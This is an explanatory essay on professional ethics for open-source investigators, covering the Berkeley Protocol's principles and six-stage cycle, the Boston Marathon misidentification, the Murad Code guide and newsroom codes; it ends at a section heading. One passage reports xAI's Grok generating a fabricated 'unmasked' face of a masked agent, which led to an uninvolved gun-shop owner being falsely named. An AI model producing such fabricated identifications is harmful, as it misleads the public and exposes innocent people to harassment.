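# Professional ethics and standards for open-source investigators, and their application to monitoring AI compute

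## What is an open-source investigation, and why does it need rules of its own?

An open-source investigation uses open-source information to gather facts and evidence on a defined question. Open-source information is anything that a member of the public can observe, buy or request without special legal status or unauthorised access. Satellite images, planning permits, company filings and videos on social media all qualify. The practice is older than the internet, and in the early and middle twentieth century it relied mainly on foreign radio broadcasts and newspapers. The web, and later smartphones and social media, greatly increased the supply of information and let people with no official role do the work from home. The name is unrelated to open-source software, which is code that anyone may inspect and reuse.

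### Open and closed sources

These definitions come from the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a guide for people who investigate war crimes and human rights abuses. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, published it. The protocol describes three ways to obtain open-source information.

Observation means going to a website and looking. A site that requires a log-in still counts if anyone may register where access is legal and the investigator breaches no privacy or security control. Purchase covers paywalled databases and services that sell to everybody. A service that sells only to police forces or licensed private investigators falls outside the definition. Request means asking a state body for information under a freedom of information law, which requires the body to treat all applicants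 alike. Emailing a company to ask for its records does not count, even if the company provides them.

Closed-source information is information that law or access controls restrict. An investigator can still get it lawfully through a private channel, such as a court order or an offer from someone who has it. Information gained through conversation is also closed-source, and the Protocol treats this as the clearest dividing line. An investigator can read a construction worker's public post as part of open-source work, but messaging the worker with a question goes beyond it.

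Other cases are harder to classify. Under the Protocol, hacked and leaked files posted online are "technically" open because anyone can read them, though law and ethics may restrict their use. But a later paragraph says that privileged or classified material may not count as open even when the public can see it. Material on the dark web, the part of the internet that needs special software to reach, counts as open if the investigator can reach it without breaking into anything. An investigator who harvests data against a website's terms of service may be barred from the site without having broken any law. The label "open" therefore describes how an investigator obtained information, and does little to determine what the investigator may do with it.

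### Investigation, intelligence and evidence

Many practitioners use "open-source intelligence", or OSINT, as a name for the whole field. The Protocol distinguishes open-source intelligence from open-source investigation by purpose. Intelligence informs a decision, most often a military or political one. The CIA's *IC OSINT Strategy Rollout* (2024) defines OSINT as intelligence from publicly or commercially available information that addresses "specific intelligence priorities, requirements, or gaps". An investigation aims to establish facts. A war crimes team might use open-source intelligence to decide whether a town is safe to visit, and an open-source investigation to find out who shelled it. "Evidence" means information that can help to prove a fact in legal proceedings, and the Protocol warns against using the word for information in general.

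The distinction affects which rules make sense. An intelligence analyst can give an official a tentative judgement in private. An investigator usually produces findings for a court or the public. Others have to be able to check those findings, and the people they concern may want to respond.

Many kinds of people carry out open-source investigations. Investigators for international courts and UN commissions of inquiry often need open sources because they start long after the events, lack police powers, or cannot enter the country. Human rights researchers document abuses for NGOs, and reporters use the same techniques to verify footage. Volunteers work with groups such as Bellingcat, an investigative journalism organisation, and Trace Labs, which searches for missing people. Arms-control analysts follow weapons programmes, and commercial analysts sell their findings to clients. Some investigators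 now track AI data centres and the specialised chips inside them. The research group Epoch AI, for example, keeps a public database of large sites.

### Why public information is not free to use

Rules about gathering information tend to control access. For example, a judge must approve a warrant, or a source must agree to talk. Open-source investigators mostly don't need anyone's permission to look, so restraint has to come later, in what they collect, keep, combine and publish. *Ethical Considerations for Open-Source Investigations into International Crimes* (Koenig, 2024) describes a gap, which law and ethical codes have been slow to fill, between what technology lets investigators do and what they should do.

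People keep some claim to privacy in things they have posted online. Someone who shares a video in a small hobby forum expects a different audience than someone who addresses a rally. The Berkeley Protocol tells investigators to consider how much privacy people can reasonably expect in each digital space. It adds that some jurisdictions require extra permissions or safeguards for persistently monitoring an individual, or for systematically collecting personal data and storing it long term.

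A separate risk is that harmless pieces of public information can reveal something sensitive when combined. This is called the mosaic effect, an idea that comes from a theory of intelligence gathering. The Protocol applies it mainly to anonymised data sets, because an analyst who merges enough of them may be able to re-identify people. Koenig extends it to published findings, where one innocuous detail may be the last piece a skilled reader needs to identify a protected witness. Coordinates are a common example. Publishing the spot from which someone filmed an attack lets readers check an organisation's reasoning, but it may also show the attackers where that person lives.

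Doxxing is publishing a person's private or identifying details in a way that exposes them to harassment or harm. The details may be accurate and already public. After the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, several civil society investigators posted personal information about alleged rioters. According to Koenig, this created serious risks of retaliation against the people they named, their relatives and bystanders.

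### The Boston Marathon misidentification

The standard example of harm from an open-source investigation is the search for the Boston Marathon bombers in 2013. On 15 April, two bombs exploded near the finish line, killing three people and injuring 264. Reddit users set up a forum called Find Boston Bombers to search photographs of the crowd for suspects. According to the BBC's *Boston bombing*, they picked out spectators for looking away from the race or carrying a bag like the bomber's. One was a 17-year-old boy, and hours later the *New York Post* put the same pictures of him and a friend on its front page. Neither had anything to do with the attack, and the boy told ABC News that he feared for his life.

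Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student at Brown University, had by then been missing for a month, and his family was running a Facebook page to find him. In *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, Starbird, Maddock and colleagues (2014) used about 10.6 million tweets to reconstruct what happened next. At 5:10 pm on 18 April, the FBI released grainy images of two suspects and asked the public for help. At 7:39 pm, a former classmate of Tripathi's tweeted that he looked like the second suspect. Reddit users took up the comparison in a thread. People began posting abuse on the family's page, and the family took the page down shortly after 10 pm, according to WGBH (2013), a Boston public broadcaster. Until about 2 am, the rumour spread slowly, at one to three tweets a minute, most of them openly speculative.

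Then, at 2:43 am, a Twitter user wrote that Boston police had identified two suspects, "Mike Mulugeta" and Sunil Tripathi. Seven minutes later another user attributed the names to the police scanner, which lets the public listen to officers' radio conversations. (Starbird and colleagues print both times as "pm", but their tweet counts place them before dawn.) Neither message was true. *A closer look at the man wrongfully accused* (2015), in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, explains that the first name came from an officer spelling out a surname, "M as in Mike, Mulugeta", in a matter unrelated to the bombing. Nobody on the scanner had mentioned Tripathi.

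Between 2:40 and 3 am, the false tweets rose from 40 in ten minutes to 4,690. Journalists from AP, CNN, Bloomberg and Reuters phoned the family during the night, and Tripathi's sister had 58 missed calls between 3 and 4 am. Just before 6:40 am, the FBI and news outlets named the real suspects, the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev. Tripathi's body was found on 23 April. He had killed himself on 16 March, the day he went missing. Reddit's leadership and users apologised to the family for "the pain they have had to endure" (quoted in The World, 2016).

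The FBI images, the missing-person page and the police radio were all open to the public, so nobody in this chain needed to hack an account or obtain a secret document. Users mishandled this material by treating a resemblance as a lead, publishing a name before anyone had tested it, and repeating a claim about the scanner without checking what officers had said. Starbird and colleagues counted 22,819 tweets that spread the error and 4,485 that corrected it, a ratio of about five to one. Two other false rumours about the bombing had worse ratios, 18 to one and 44 to one.

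A written rule against all this existed at the time. Marcus DiPaola, a freelance photojournalist who was using Reddit's scanner transcripts to find scenes to photograph, had posted basic principles for the site's users. CJR reports that he listed the names of suspects, victims and people who had merely been in the area under "Unethical". The reporters who called the family presumably knew a similar rule, so knowing it was not enough to ensure good conduct that night.

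Some observers doubted that rules could help. Charlie Beckett, who directed the journalism think tank POLIS, told the BBC that such public investigations were unstoppable. A Reddit user argued that innocent people will always come under suspicion, and that it is the police's job to sort the leads. A shooting at Brown University in December 2025 gives both views some support. A local Reddit user urged police to look into a Nissan with Florida plates, other users told him to contact the FBI, and his information led police to the gunman (O'Brien, 2025, *How the ‘Reddit Detective Agency’ and surveillance technology helped find the suspect*). The forum was largely free of harmful accusations, and its chief moderator remembered Boston and did not want a witch hunt.

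On X, meanwhile, accounts with millions of followers were promoting suspicion of a current Brown student who had no part in the attack. *Brown University shooting* (Cercone, 2025) reports that users compared his photograph with a police image, claimed that his gait matched, and took the disappearance of university web pages about him as a sign of guilt. The university replied that it often takes such steps to protect someone from doxxing. The student received death threats. The person with the useful tip, which concerned a car, had passed it to people who could test it, while users on X falsely identified a blurred figure to a mass audience. A norm had taken hold in one moderated forum but had little influence elsewhere.

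Image generators have since made the first step of the Boston error easier. After a masked immigration agent shot Renee Good in Minneapolis in January 2026, users asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to "unmask" him, and it produced a face. Experts told NPR (2026) that AI cannot recover a hidden face in this way, so, unlike the pictures the Boston sleuths compared, this one was not a photograph of a real person. People then circulated it under a name that belonged to the owner of a gun shop in Missouri, as Tuquero (2026) found in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*.

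Expert supervision may do more to prevent harm than urging investigators to behave well. Mukhopadhyay, Venkatagiri and Luther (2024) note in *OSINT Research Studios* that crowds working without experts have misidentified and doxxed people, while crowds directed by experts have sometimes done better. In their trial, 30 trained students carried out tasks for five professional investigators, who praised the speed and safety of the work. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the evaluation was small and qualitative.

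### Law, codes and guidance

The rules for investigators differ in whom they bind. Law binds everyone in its jurisdiction, though its requirements can be stricter for some people than for others. Koenig gives the example of a police officer who may need a warrant to monitor a social media page that a private citizen can watch freely. Professional codes bind the members of a profession or the staff of an organisation. A professional body can discipline a lawyer and a newsroom can dismiss a reporter, but a volunteer working independently has no professional body or employer that could expel them.

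The Berkeley Protocol is guidance, so it is not binding, although it uses the word "standards" and sets out principles from competence to data minimisation. It can still matter in practice. Courts that admit open-source material typically want proof of its authenticity and of its chain of custody, the record of who held an item, when, and what they did to it. If an investigator ignores the guidance, a judge may give the material little weight. An employer can also write guidance into its staff rules, which makes it a code. The Reddit users of 2013 had none of this. Even in 2020, the Protocol stated that the field had no universal guidelines.

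Borrowing an existing code would not have solved the problem either, because the field took its methods from several professions whose duties conflict. Social scientists in the United States must do no harm and must weigh the benefits of research against its risks. Journalists must give the public an accurate account. Lawyers in most jurisdictions put the interests of their clients and of the legal profession first. Koenig, who describes these differences, proposes that investigators consult the law, then their own code, then a few shared values.

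Professional rules conflict over everyday techniques. Newsrooms often forbid reporters to misrepresent who they are, but a human rights researcher may use an online account that doesn't show their real name (a "virtual identity" or "sock puppet") to protect the investigation and the people in it. Journalists prefer to name their sources so that readers can judge them, while social scientists often prefer to keep theirs anonymous.

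Suppose a reporter, a sociologist and a lawyer together trace a video to the balcony where it was filmed. The reporter has a reason to publish the address, because it lets readers verify the finding. The sociologist has a reason to withhold it, because the person who filmed the video may still live there. The lawyer has to consider what serves the client, which might mean showing the address only to a court. All three used the same satellite image and method, but each could follow their own professional code and, in doing so, make a colleague break theirs.

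## What does the Berkeley Protocol ask of an investigator?

The Berkeley Protocol asks investigators to work so that a court could rely on their findings, even when a trial is a remote possibility. They should record how they searched, collect only the material they need, keep it unaltered, test whether it is genuine, and look for facts that contradict their theory. The Protocol sets out fourteen principles and a six-stage working cycle. It doesn't recommend particular software, because software changes faster than investigative methods do.

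### Origin, audience and standing

The Berkeley Protocol project began in 2009, when the Human Rights Center at Berkeley brought together lawyers, technologists, journalists and activists to discuss how digital technology could help expose human rights violations. In 2017, a workshop in Bellagio, Italy, addressed the need for global guidance on digital investigations that support legal cases. In 2019, a meeting at the University of Essex covered ethics and another in The Hague covered law. The drafters also held more than 150 consultations with experts. OHCHR and the Center launched an advance version in December 2020. The final edition followed in 2022 with the same eight chapters and five annexes. There appears to be no later revision.

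The Berkeley Protocol is modeled on two earlier UN texts. Lawyers and forensic scientists searching for disappeared people in the 1980s developed the Minnesota Protocol (1991), which sets standards for investigating suspicious deaths. The Istanbul Protocol (1999) shows doctors and lawyers how to document the physical and psychological effects of torture so that their records can serve as evidence. Both give outsiders a standard for judging an investigation, and the Berkeley Protocol aims to do the same for online investigations.

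The Protocol is mainly for staff of international tribunals, national war crimes units, UN commissions of inquiry and NGOs. It is also meant for independent researchers, who are often the first to publish, and for judges who must decide how far to trust an online investigation. The Protocol acknowledges that its requirements may be stricter than those usual in journalism, and *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) argues that it does not work for reporters.

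The Protocol creates no body to certify investigators or hear complaints about them, so its influence depends on people choosing to adopt it, and many have. *Digital Investigations of Systematic and Conflict-Related Sexual Violence* (Koenig, 2025) calls it well known and widely used among digital investigators, though Koenig helped coordinate its drafting and is not a neutral judge. Investigators in Ukraine made their own translation. In May 2026, the National Human Rights Commission of Thailand (2026) held a lecture on it for staff, with OHCHR's support.

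### The fourteen principles

The Protocol sorts its principles into professional, methodological and ethical ones.

| Group | Principle | What an investigator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | Accountability | Document each step from discovery to report, and be ready to explain it in court |
| | Competency | Have the training each task needs, credit other people's work, and report gaps |
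| | Objectivity | Test several hypotheses, and counter bias in oneself and in search engines |
| | Legality | Know which laws apply, including those on privacy |
| | Security awareness | Understand the threats, and leave as small a digital trail as possible |
| Methodological | Accuracy | Rely on credible material, admit weaknesses, and avoid overstating conclusions |
| | Data minimisation | Collect only what a stated purpose requires |
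| | Preservation | Save relevant material before it disappears, and keep it usable |
| | Security by design | Use equipment and systems that are secure and anonymous by default |
| Ethical | Dignity | Protect the rights and safety of everyone affected, including the accused, and show no more suffering than necessary |
| | Humility | Know the limits of one's knowledge, consult experts, and correct errors |
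| | Inclusivity | Seek a range of perspectives, and consider who is missing from online material |
| | Independence | Avoid or manage conflicts of interest, and resist improper influence |
| | Transparency | Avoid misrepresenting oneself to others |

Some of these names are easy to misread. The Protocol uses "transparency" to mean how investigators present themselves online, and places openness about methods under accountability. It still allows virtual identities for security, within limits. Security by design covers equipment, while security awareness covers the person using it. An investigator on an anonymised connection can undo its protection by logging in to a personal account.

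A search engine's results vary with the user's device, location and search history, so the Protocol advises running several queries on several engines to keep the search objective. Even a thorough search will miss people who post little or nothing. Where women share a phone with male relatives, for example, they may not mention sexual violence online, so a researcher who counts posts would underestimate how common it is.

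Accountability and security can conflict. A log that lets a judge follow an investigation also contains much of what an investigator wants to hide, such as the accounts they used and the people who helped them. The Protocol suggests keeping operational details separate from the findings that the team will have to disclose, but this only partly solves the problem. In a criminal trial, prosecutors may have to give the defence material from anywhere in the investigation, and a court may refuse to keep a witness's name secret, so an investigator cannot safely promise anyone confidentiality.

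### Collecting too much and too little

The sharpest conflict is between data minimisation and preservation. Under the Protocol, investigators should collect an item only if it is necessary for a purpose they can state and collecting it is proportionate. This test, adapted from the GDPR, favours choosing items by hand over collecting them in bulk, although bulk collection may be appropriate in some cases. A team that downloads thousands of accounts may not know what it holds, which makes it hard to protect the people in the data. It also has to pay for storage and review. If the case goes to trial, prosecutors may need to search the whole collection for material they must disclose.

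Preservation guards against the loss of evidence. Social media companies remove posts that break their rules, and users delete or edit their own. Graphic footage may be strong evidence of a crime, but it is also among the material most likely to disappear.

The Protocol treats the two errors as equally important and does not rank the principles. Investigators have to judge each item separately. Early in a case, when they cannot yet tell what will matter, they may end up collecting too much. They should still be able to explain why each item might be relevant, and should record the reason.

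If an investigator doesn't save a video and the platform deletes it, it may be gone for good. An investigator who saves too much can delete the surplus later, but by then a hacker may have copied it, and unexplained deletions can cause trouble in court. The Protocol therefore recommends written policies on keeping and deleting data, and a log of what was deleted, when and why.

Minimisation can also make an investigation unfair if the team defines "relevant" too narrowly. If a team saves only the clips that support its theory, it may lose a video that could clear the suspect. The team has to state its purpose as a question to answer, such as who carried out an attack, so that material pointing away from the suspect also counts as relevant.

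### One video through the six stages

In a hypothetical case, an NGO is investigating attacks on schools during a civil war. A researcher finds a 40-second video of men in uniform setting fire to a school. The anonymous account that posted it names the village in the caption and says that a particular army battalion burned the school that morning.

International criminal courts generally consider whether an item is relevant, whether it helps to prove a disputed fact, and whether its value as evidence outweighs any harm to the fairness of the trial. They tend to admit evidence more readily than some national courts. Even if the video is certain to be admissible, the researcher's records affect how much weight the court gives it.

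**Online inquiry** begins before the researcher finds the video. They write down the research question, the established facts, their assumptions and what they don't know. They list search terms in every relevant language, and note what would count for and against the battalion's guilt. The work includes searching, which aims to answer a defined question, and monitoring, which means checking a fixed list of accounts or keywords over time, with a reason for each entry. The researcher records the search engine, the terms and the path that led to the video, but doesn't need to save every result. This log is the best answer if the defence later suggests that the NGO looked only for crimes by the army.

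In the **preliminary assessment**, the researcher decides whether to collect the video. It is clearly relevant. They look briefly at the account and check for earlier copies to see whether the video is reliable enough to keep. Because the platform may well remove violent footage, they decide to save the best available copy now and continue checking afterwards. They also consider whether the file could damage the NGO's systems and what legal duties come with holding it.

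**Collection** means taking a copy. For evidence in court, the Protocol's minimum is the web address, the page's HTML source code, and a capture of the full page showing the date and time. The researcher should also save the video file, its metadata (such as the upload time and the account's ID number), and any comments that help explain it. They record their own name, their computer's IP address, any virtual identity they used, and the exact time.

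Finally, they calculate a hash value, a string of characters that software derives from the contents of a file. The string changes if the file does. If a defence lawyer suspects that the NGO cut the last ten seconds, an expert can recalculate the hash and compare the two values. A hash cannot reveal changes made before the researcher downloaded the file.

These details matter more when the source is anonymous. In the Al Hassan case, which concerned crimes in Mali, prosecutors at the International Criminal Court wanted to use seven photographs from the website of a UN mission. According to Koenig, they argued that the photographs showed sufficient signs of authenticity because each carried the photographer's name and the date. The school video has no named author, and its only date comes from the person who posted it.

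**Preservation** keeps the file usable and shows that nobody has tampered with it. The researcher stores an untouched evidentiary copy and does all work on a separate working copy. The Protocol repeats IT experts' usual advice to keep at least three copies, on at least two types of storage, with one in a different place. Archivists can periodically recalculate the hashes of randomly chosen files to detect decay.

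The chain of custody starts at collection. In this case it might show that the researcher downloaded the video at 14:05 on 3 May, moved it to the NGO's archive at 14:30 and gave a copy to a prosecutor in September. If a week were missing from the record, the defence could argue that someone had altered or replaced the file. The chain doesn't cover the video's earlier history. The person who posted it may have received it in a private message, which is why the Protocol recommends the phrase "first copy found online" over "first copy online".

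**Verification** tests whether the video is what the caption claims. The Protocol divides the work into source, technical and content analysis, and tells investigators to compare the results:

- Source analysis examines whoever posted the video. The researcher checks whether the account's other posts suggest someone in that country, whether it has links to a party in the war, and how soon after the fire it posted. Failing to identify the author does not usually make a video unusable.
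- Technical analysis examines the file. Camera metadata could give a time and place, but platforms often strip it out during uploading. A forensic specialist can look for signs of editing.
- Content analysis examines what the video shows. The researcher matches a water tower and a line of hills to satellite images of the village (geolocation). They use the shadows to estimate the time of day (chronolocation), and look for outside confirmation, such as a burnt roof on the next day's satellite image.

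In the invented case, the place matches and the roof has burned, but the shadows suggest late afternoon, while the caption gives the time as morning. The person who posted the video may have made a careless mistake or may not have been there. The face of one of the men is visible, but the researcher does not try to name him. The Protocol warns that identifying people from their features usually takes a forensic expert. In 2013, Reddit users who compared photographs without one wrongly identified a man as a suspect in the Boston Marathon bombing.

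**Investigative analysis** combines the video with everything else the team knows. Lawyers distinguish evidence that a crime took place from "linkage" evidence, which connects the crime to the person on trial. The school video is good evidence of arson, but only the caption connects the arson to the battalion. The researcher maps the battalion's movements and finds a second video, which places the battalion 60 kilometres away that afternoon.

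That second video may clear the battalion, so the researcher has to preserve it as carefully as the first and include it in the report. Many criminal systems require prosecutors to hand over anything that might help the defence. NGO staff seldom have this legal duty, but the Protocol recommends that all investigators look for both incriminating and exonerating facts as far as they can. The researcher then returns to the searching stage of the cycle to find out which other unit wears that uniform.

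Weak linkage can lead to an acquittal. In 2024, the judges in the Al Hassan case acquitted the defendant of all the sexual violence charges. According to Koenig, most of them accepted that sexual violence had occurred but did not find enough evidence to connect it to him. The outcome also depends on the standard of proof. International courts usually require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while UN commissions of inquiry mostly ask for "reasonable grounds to believe", so evidence that supports a finding in a UN report may not be enough for a conviction.

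### Generative AI and synthetic media

The final edition of the Berkeley Protocol came out a few months before ChatGPT. Its drafters knew about synthetic images, and the cover of the advance version is a deepfake satellite picture. The Protocol warns that digital data is easy to manipulate and that algorithms may bias an analysis, but it has no procedure for video generated entirely by AI.

The Berkeley Protocol requires investigators to understand the software they use, and either they or its developers must be able to explain it in court. This rule is still relevant now that investigators use AI. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Open Source Investigation Labs* (2025) describes programs that count words in large sets of messages to find trending topics, and others that estimate whether the writers feel positively or negatively about something. A large language model is much harder to explain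 to a judge than a word count, because the model's developers can describe how they trained it but usually cannot show why it gave a particular answer.

An investigator could still comply by using such a model only to find leads. The model might pick out 50 posts about the burned school from a collection of 100,000, and the investigator would then read and verify those 50. The court would not have to trust the model's judgement of any post. The defence could still ask what the rejected posts contained, so the investigator should also check a sample of them.

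Other parts of the Protocol transfer fairly easily. It asks investigators who use automated monitoring to record each tool's name and version and what they entered into it. With a chatbot, that would mean saving the prompts and the model version. An annex on choosing new tools includes questions about where a tool stores data and who can see it. A researcher should know the answers before uploading a witness's video to a commercial AI service.

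Synthetic video is the bigger problem, because it weakens several of the checks on the school video. An investigator could produce a hash and a complete chain of custody just as easily for a fake. Missing metadata proves little, because platforms remove it from genuine footage too. Even geolocation is less convincing than it was, because a match between the hills in a clip and the hills on a map no longer shows that a camera was there. In the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions*, staff of WITNESS, a group that helps people use video to defend human rights, warn that AI-generated content now mimics authentic scenes and locations.

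Investigators therefore have to rely more on source analysis and outside corroboration. Someone who fabricates a video of a fire cannot easily alter a satellite company's archive to show a burnt roof. Investigators can also check who posted a clip first and whether anyone else recorded the event, though these checks take longer and sometimes produce no answer.

Newer guidance covers parts of the problem. The *Leiden Guidelines on the Use of Digitally Derived Evidence* (2022) explain how international courts have treated digital evidence, but they draw on cases only up to December 2021. In TRIED, a benchmark for tools that detect synthetic media, WITNESS (2025) asks developers and standards bodies to build transparent detectors that work across languages and cultures. In December 2025, three groups released a guide to generative AI for civil society organisations in general. The guide does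 not encourage them to adopt the technology, according to CADE's *New guide outlines how civil society organisations can approach generative AI responsibly*. None of these is a supplement to the Protocol, so investigators still have to work out how its six stages apply to AI.

### The Murad Code guide

The fullest addition to the Protocol since 2020 concerns sexual violence in conflict. The Protocol does not cover particular crimes, and sexual violence carries unusual risks for the people in the footage. The Murad Code, named after the Yazidi activist and Nobel laureate Nadia Murad, already set standards for anyone who gathers information about such violence. The Institute for International Criminal Investigations (IICI), which leads the project, published the official version in 2022 and counts 10 principles and 86 commitments in it. Most of these are written for investigators who speak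 with survivors, so people who worked only with online material often did not realise that the code applied to them.

Consent is the hardest requirement to apply to open-source work. The code requires a survivor's express informed consent before an investigator uses or shares their information. Suppose the school video also showed a soldier assaulting a woman. The researcher may not know who she is or whether she is alive. Koenig points out that the survivor's partner or attacker could read a direct message, and that exposure can lead to reprisals, including killings by members of the community. If the victim is a child, downloading the video may itself be a crime. In such cases, following the usual advice to save graphic footage before it disappears could be dangerous or illegal.

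Specialists disagreed about whether to encourage online work on these crimes. Some feared that judges would come to expect digital evidence and would trust survivors less without it, after advocates had spent years working to have survivors' testimony accepted on its own. Some experienced investigators worried about untrained people handling the material. Others, according to Koenig, wanted to collect more evidence because convictions were so rare.

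IICI and the Berkeley center tried to address these concerns in a companion guide. IICI invited comments on the *Pilot version of the Open Source Practitioner’s Guide to the Murad Code* (2025) until the end of June and announced the finished guide that December, in English, French, Ukrainian and Arabic. The *Open-Source Practitioner’s Guide to the Murad Code* covers preparation, investigation and verification, and reporting. It deals with consent for the use of public information, child sexual abuse material, and how to preserve footage responsibly. It is also meant for people who come across such footage while looking for something else, as the researcher in the school case did.

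The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), which investigates abuses in Ukraine, Sudan and elsewhere, reviewed a draft and describes its own practice in *A milestone in standards for CRSV investigations*. Before a project starts, staff must explain what it would add and whether another organisation is better placed to do it. They store sensitive files where only essential colleagues can open them and follow a "Do Not Touch" rule for material that may be illegal to possess. CIR rarely publishes data on sexual violence.

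CIR's investigators seldom find footage of the crime itself. They have been more useful when survivors had already identified a detention site, because they could then use satellite data and social media to work out which units and commanders were there. The Al Hassan prosecutors lacked this kind of linkage evidence. CIR also admits that its staff find long protocols hard to absorb and apply without mistakes, and that busy teams struggle to make time for every step.

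## How do newsroom and NGO codes differ from the Protocol?

Newsroom and NGO codes differ from the Berkeley Protocol mainly because most of their users publish their findings, while the Protocol prepares investigators for court. Under journalists' codes, people get a chance to answer an accusation before publication. NGO guides have more on consent and staff mental health. Both have far less than the Protocol on chain of custody.

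### Five codes

Bellingcat's *Editorial Standards & Practices* applies to its researchers, editors and outside contributors. *Our Ethics* governs the investigations and media work of the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR). A small group of practitioners called ObSINT wrote the *Guidelines for Public Interest OSINT Investigations* (2023) during an EU-funded project on standards for fact-checkers. *The Responsible Open Source Investigations Workbook*, from The Engine Room, is a set of exercises for human rights researchers. The general journalism code is from the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ, 2014), an American association with nearly 5,000 members.

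The Protocol influenced most of these texts. ObSINT built on it, CIR drew on both the Protocol and ObSINT's guidelines, and The Engine Room borrowed its definition of open-source information. Bellingcat's *Notes from the Digital Field* (2023) names the Protocol among the blueprints that helped shape the organisation's handling of ethical dilemmas. SPJ's code has a separate history going back to 1926.

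| | Bellingcat | CIR | *Guidelines for Public Interest OSINT Investigations* | The Engine Room | SPJ (2014 text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Authors double-check, then colleagues review | Label anything not fully verified | Several sources, peer review, graded confidence | Each team defines its own confidence scale | Verify before release, from original sources if possible |
| Right of reply | Yes, with exceptions | No clause | No clause | No clause | Seek a response diligently |
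| Corrections | As soon as possible, noted below the article | Public, where appropriate | Timely and honest updates | A plan for errors and removal requests | Prompt, prominent and explained |
| Privacy | No private details without a full public-interest reason | Anonymise people by default, even alleged perpetrators | Minimise personal data, and disguise identities early | Blur faces, delay, or link to a post without copying it | Private people have a stronger claim than public figures |
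| Sources | No payment; anonymous tips serve only as leads | Consent guidance; credit where safe | Credit where safe; describe reliability | Informed consent; agree on credit | Name them; anonymity mainly for those in danger |
| Care of staff | No clause | No clause; warnings for audiences | Mental-health support and risk assessments | Resiliency plan, rotation, budget for therapy | Respect for colleagues; nothing on trauma |

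A missing clause doesn't prove that an organisation neglects the matter, since it may have a separate staff policy.

Bellingcat and SPJ expect investigators to ask the people they accuse for a response. Bellingcat makes exceptions for people it cannot reach, such as spies and drug lords, and for those who have declared that they will not honour its requests. Neither the other three texts nor the Protocol's fourteen principles contain this duty. Its absence matters less in a criminal case, because the defence can answer in court, but an NGO may name a company or an army officer in a report that never leads to a trial. CIR partly makes up for this by requiring its staff to include exculpatory information, but they can include only what they have found, and the accused may hold a document that no open source contains.

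Asking a suspect for a reply reveals the investigation, and the suspect may then delete the evidence. An investigator can reduce that risk by saving the material before making contact. This sequence can satisfy both the Protocol's advice on preservation and the journalist's duty to seek a response.

The Engine Room's workbook gives the most practical detail on corrections. It recommends that a team decide in advance who will read removal requests, how quickly to respond and what grounds justify taking something down. It also recommends embedding social media posts in articles, because an embedded post disappears if the uploader deletes the original. This protects the uploader but could destroy the evidence behind the article. A team that also wanted to satisfy the Protocol would have to keep a private copy that the uploader could not remove.

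The texts closest to newsrooms have the least guidance on caring for staff. Human rights researchers watch a lot of violent footage, and the Protocol covers their psychosocial safety. The Engine Room suggests tagging graphic files so that nobody opens one unprepared, and taking good notes so that nobody has to watch the footage again. Reporters who verify war footage face the same psychological risk as these researchers, so this looks like a gap in the journalists' codes rather than a real difference between the professions.

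The workbook also differs from the others because it consists largely of questions. Each member of a team picks six values from a list of about 60, including speed, compassion and truth-seeking, and ranks them. They then mark their position on a line from "never" to "yes" for practices such as monitoring a suspect's friends and family. One sample answer allows this except for the accounts of children under 16. Another allows it only if the team publishes nothing about those people. The exercise can reveal a disagreement before it causes trouble. But an outsider would struggle to use it to judge a team's conduct, because two teams could complete it honestly and then behave quite differently.

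House codes have also moved ahead of the Protocol on generative AI. Bellingcat forbids its staff and contributors to use it to create text, images or video for publication. They may use it in research, for example to help locate a photograph, if a human employee verifies the result and Bellingcat tells its audience. SPJ's 2026 revision of its code is more general. CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026) reports that the drafters avoided the term "AI" because it might date the text. Their August draft held journalists responsible for their work "regardless of the tools and technology used". SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026) reports that SPJ's members approved the revision in October with 93% in favour.

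### Pérez de Acha's case for a journalists' protocol

In March 2026, the investigative reporter Gisela Pérez de Acha argued in *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* that reporters should have their own protocol. She had helped set up a course on open-source reporting at Berkeley and taught it with Alexa Koenig. Pérez de Acha calls the Protocol a landmark and accepts much of its advice, including on security, bias and archiving. But she objects that it reads like a law, in language that journalists can barely understand, and that its drafters had a trial in mind, whereas a reporter has to tell a story to an audience on a deadline.

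She would leave out two of the Protocol's requirements. The first is data minimisation, along with the related preliminary assessments and deletion policies. In her view, these protect the legal rights of people under investigation and the integrity of a prosecution, whereas a journalist gathering public posts should ask whether they are relevant to the story. The second is a formal chain of custody. She thinks reporters should archive their material carefully for their own reasons, but that holding them to a court's standard would produce "compliance theater" without improving the journalism.

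In their place, Pérez de Acha offers six rules as a starting point, based on ideas from the Berkeley course:

1. Don't hack, however important the story is and even if someone has left the door open.
2. Don't break the law, which means learning the rules on matters such as scraping and recording calls in each country involved.
3. Don't doxx people. Naming a commander responsible for an atrocity is accountability journalism, but publishing a private person's address or daily routine is not.
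4. Don't take advantage of sources. A reporter may know someone's movements and family situation before that person knows the reporter exists.
5. Check facts against other kinds of evidence, such as witnesses and documents.
6. Verify images before publishing them, because a correction seldom travels as far as the error.

She deliberately leaves open whether reporters may misrepresent themselves, since newsrooms disagree about it.

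Pérez de Acha differs from Bellingcat on how to check facts. She recalls that in 2017 Bellingcat located the site of an execution and pointed to what looked like bloodstains in a satellite image. She considers that finding a lead, and thinks a reporter should have looked for a witness or someone who had analysed the stains. Bellingcat does nearly the reverse with anonymous sources, treating what they say as a lead that researchers must confirm by open-source or other methods that outsiders can reproduce. The two approaches guard against different errors, since an analyst can misread a dark patch in a satellite image and a witness can lie or misremember. An investigator with access to both should use each to test the other, but one who cannot reach a witness may have to publish the weaker claim that the patch is consistent with blood.

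Pérez de Acha also argues that general codes such as SPJ's do not reflect the era of social media, let alone open-source methods or AI. This was largely fair as to techniques, since SPJ's 2014 code does not mention geolocation or archiving posts. But SPJ had already told journalists to recognise that legal access to information "differs from an ethical justification to publish or broadcast", which is close to the central problem of open-source ethics. It had also rejected speed as an excuse for inaccuracy. The October revision answers part of her criticism by covering machine-generated content and verification, but the SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's list of topics does not include open-source methods.

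### Is the Protocol too rigid for a newsroom?

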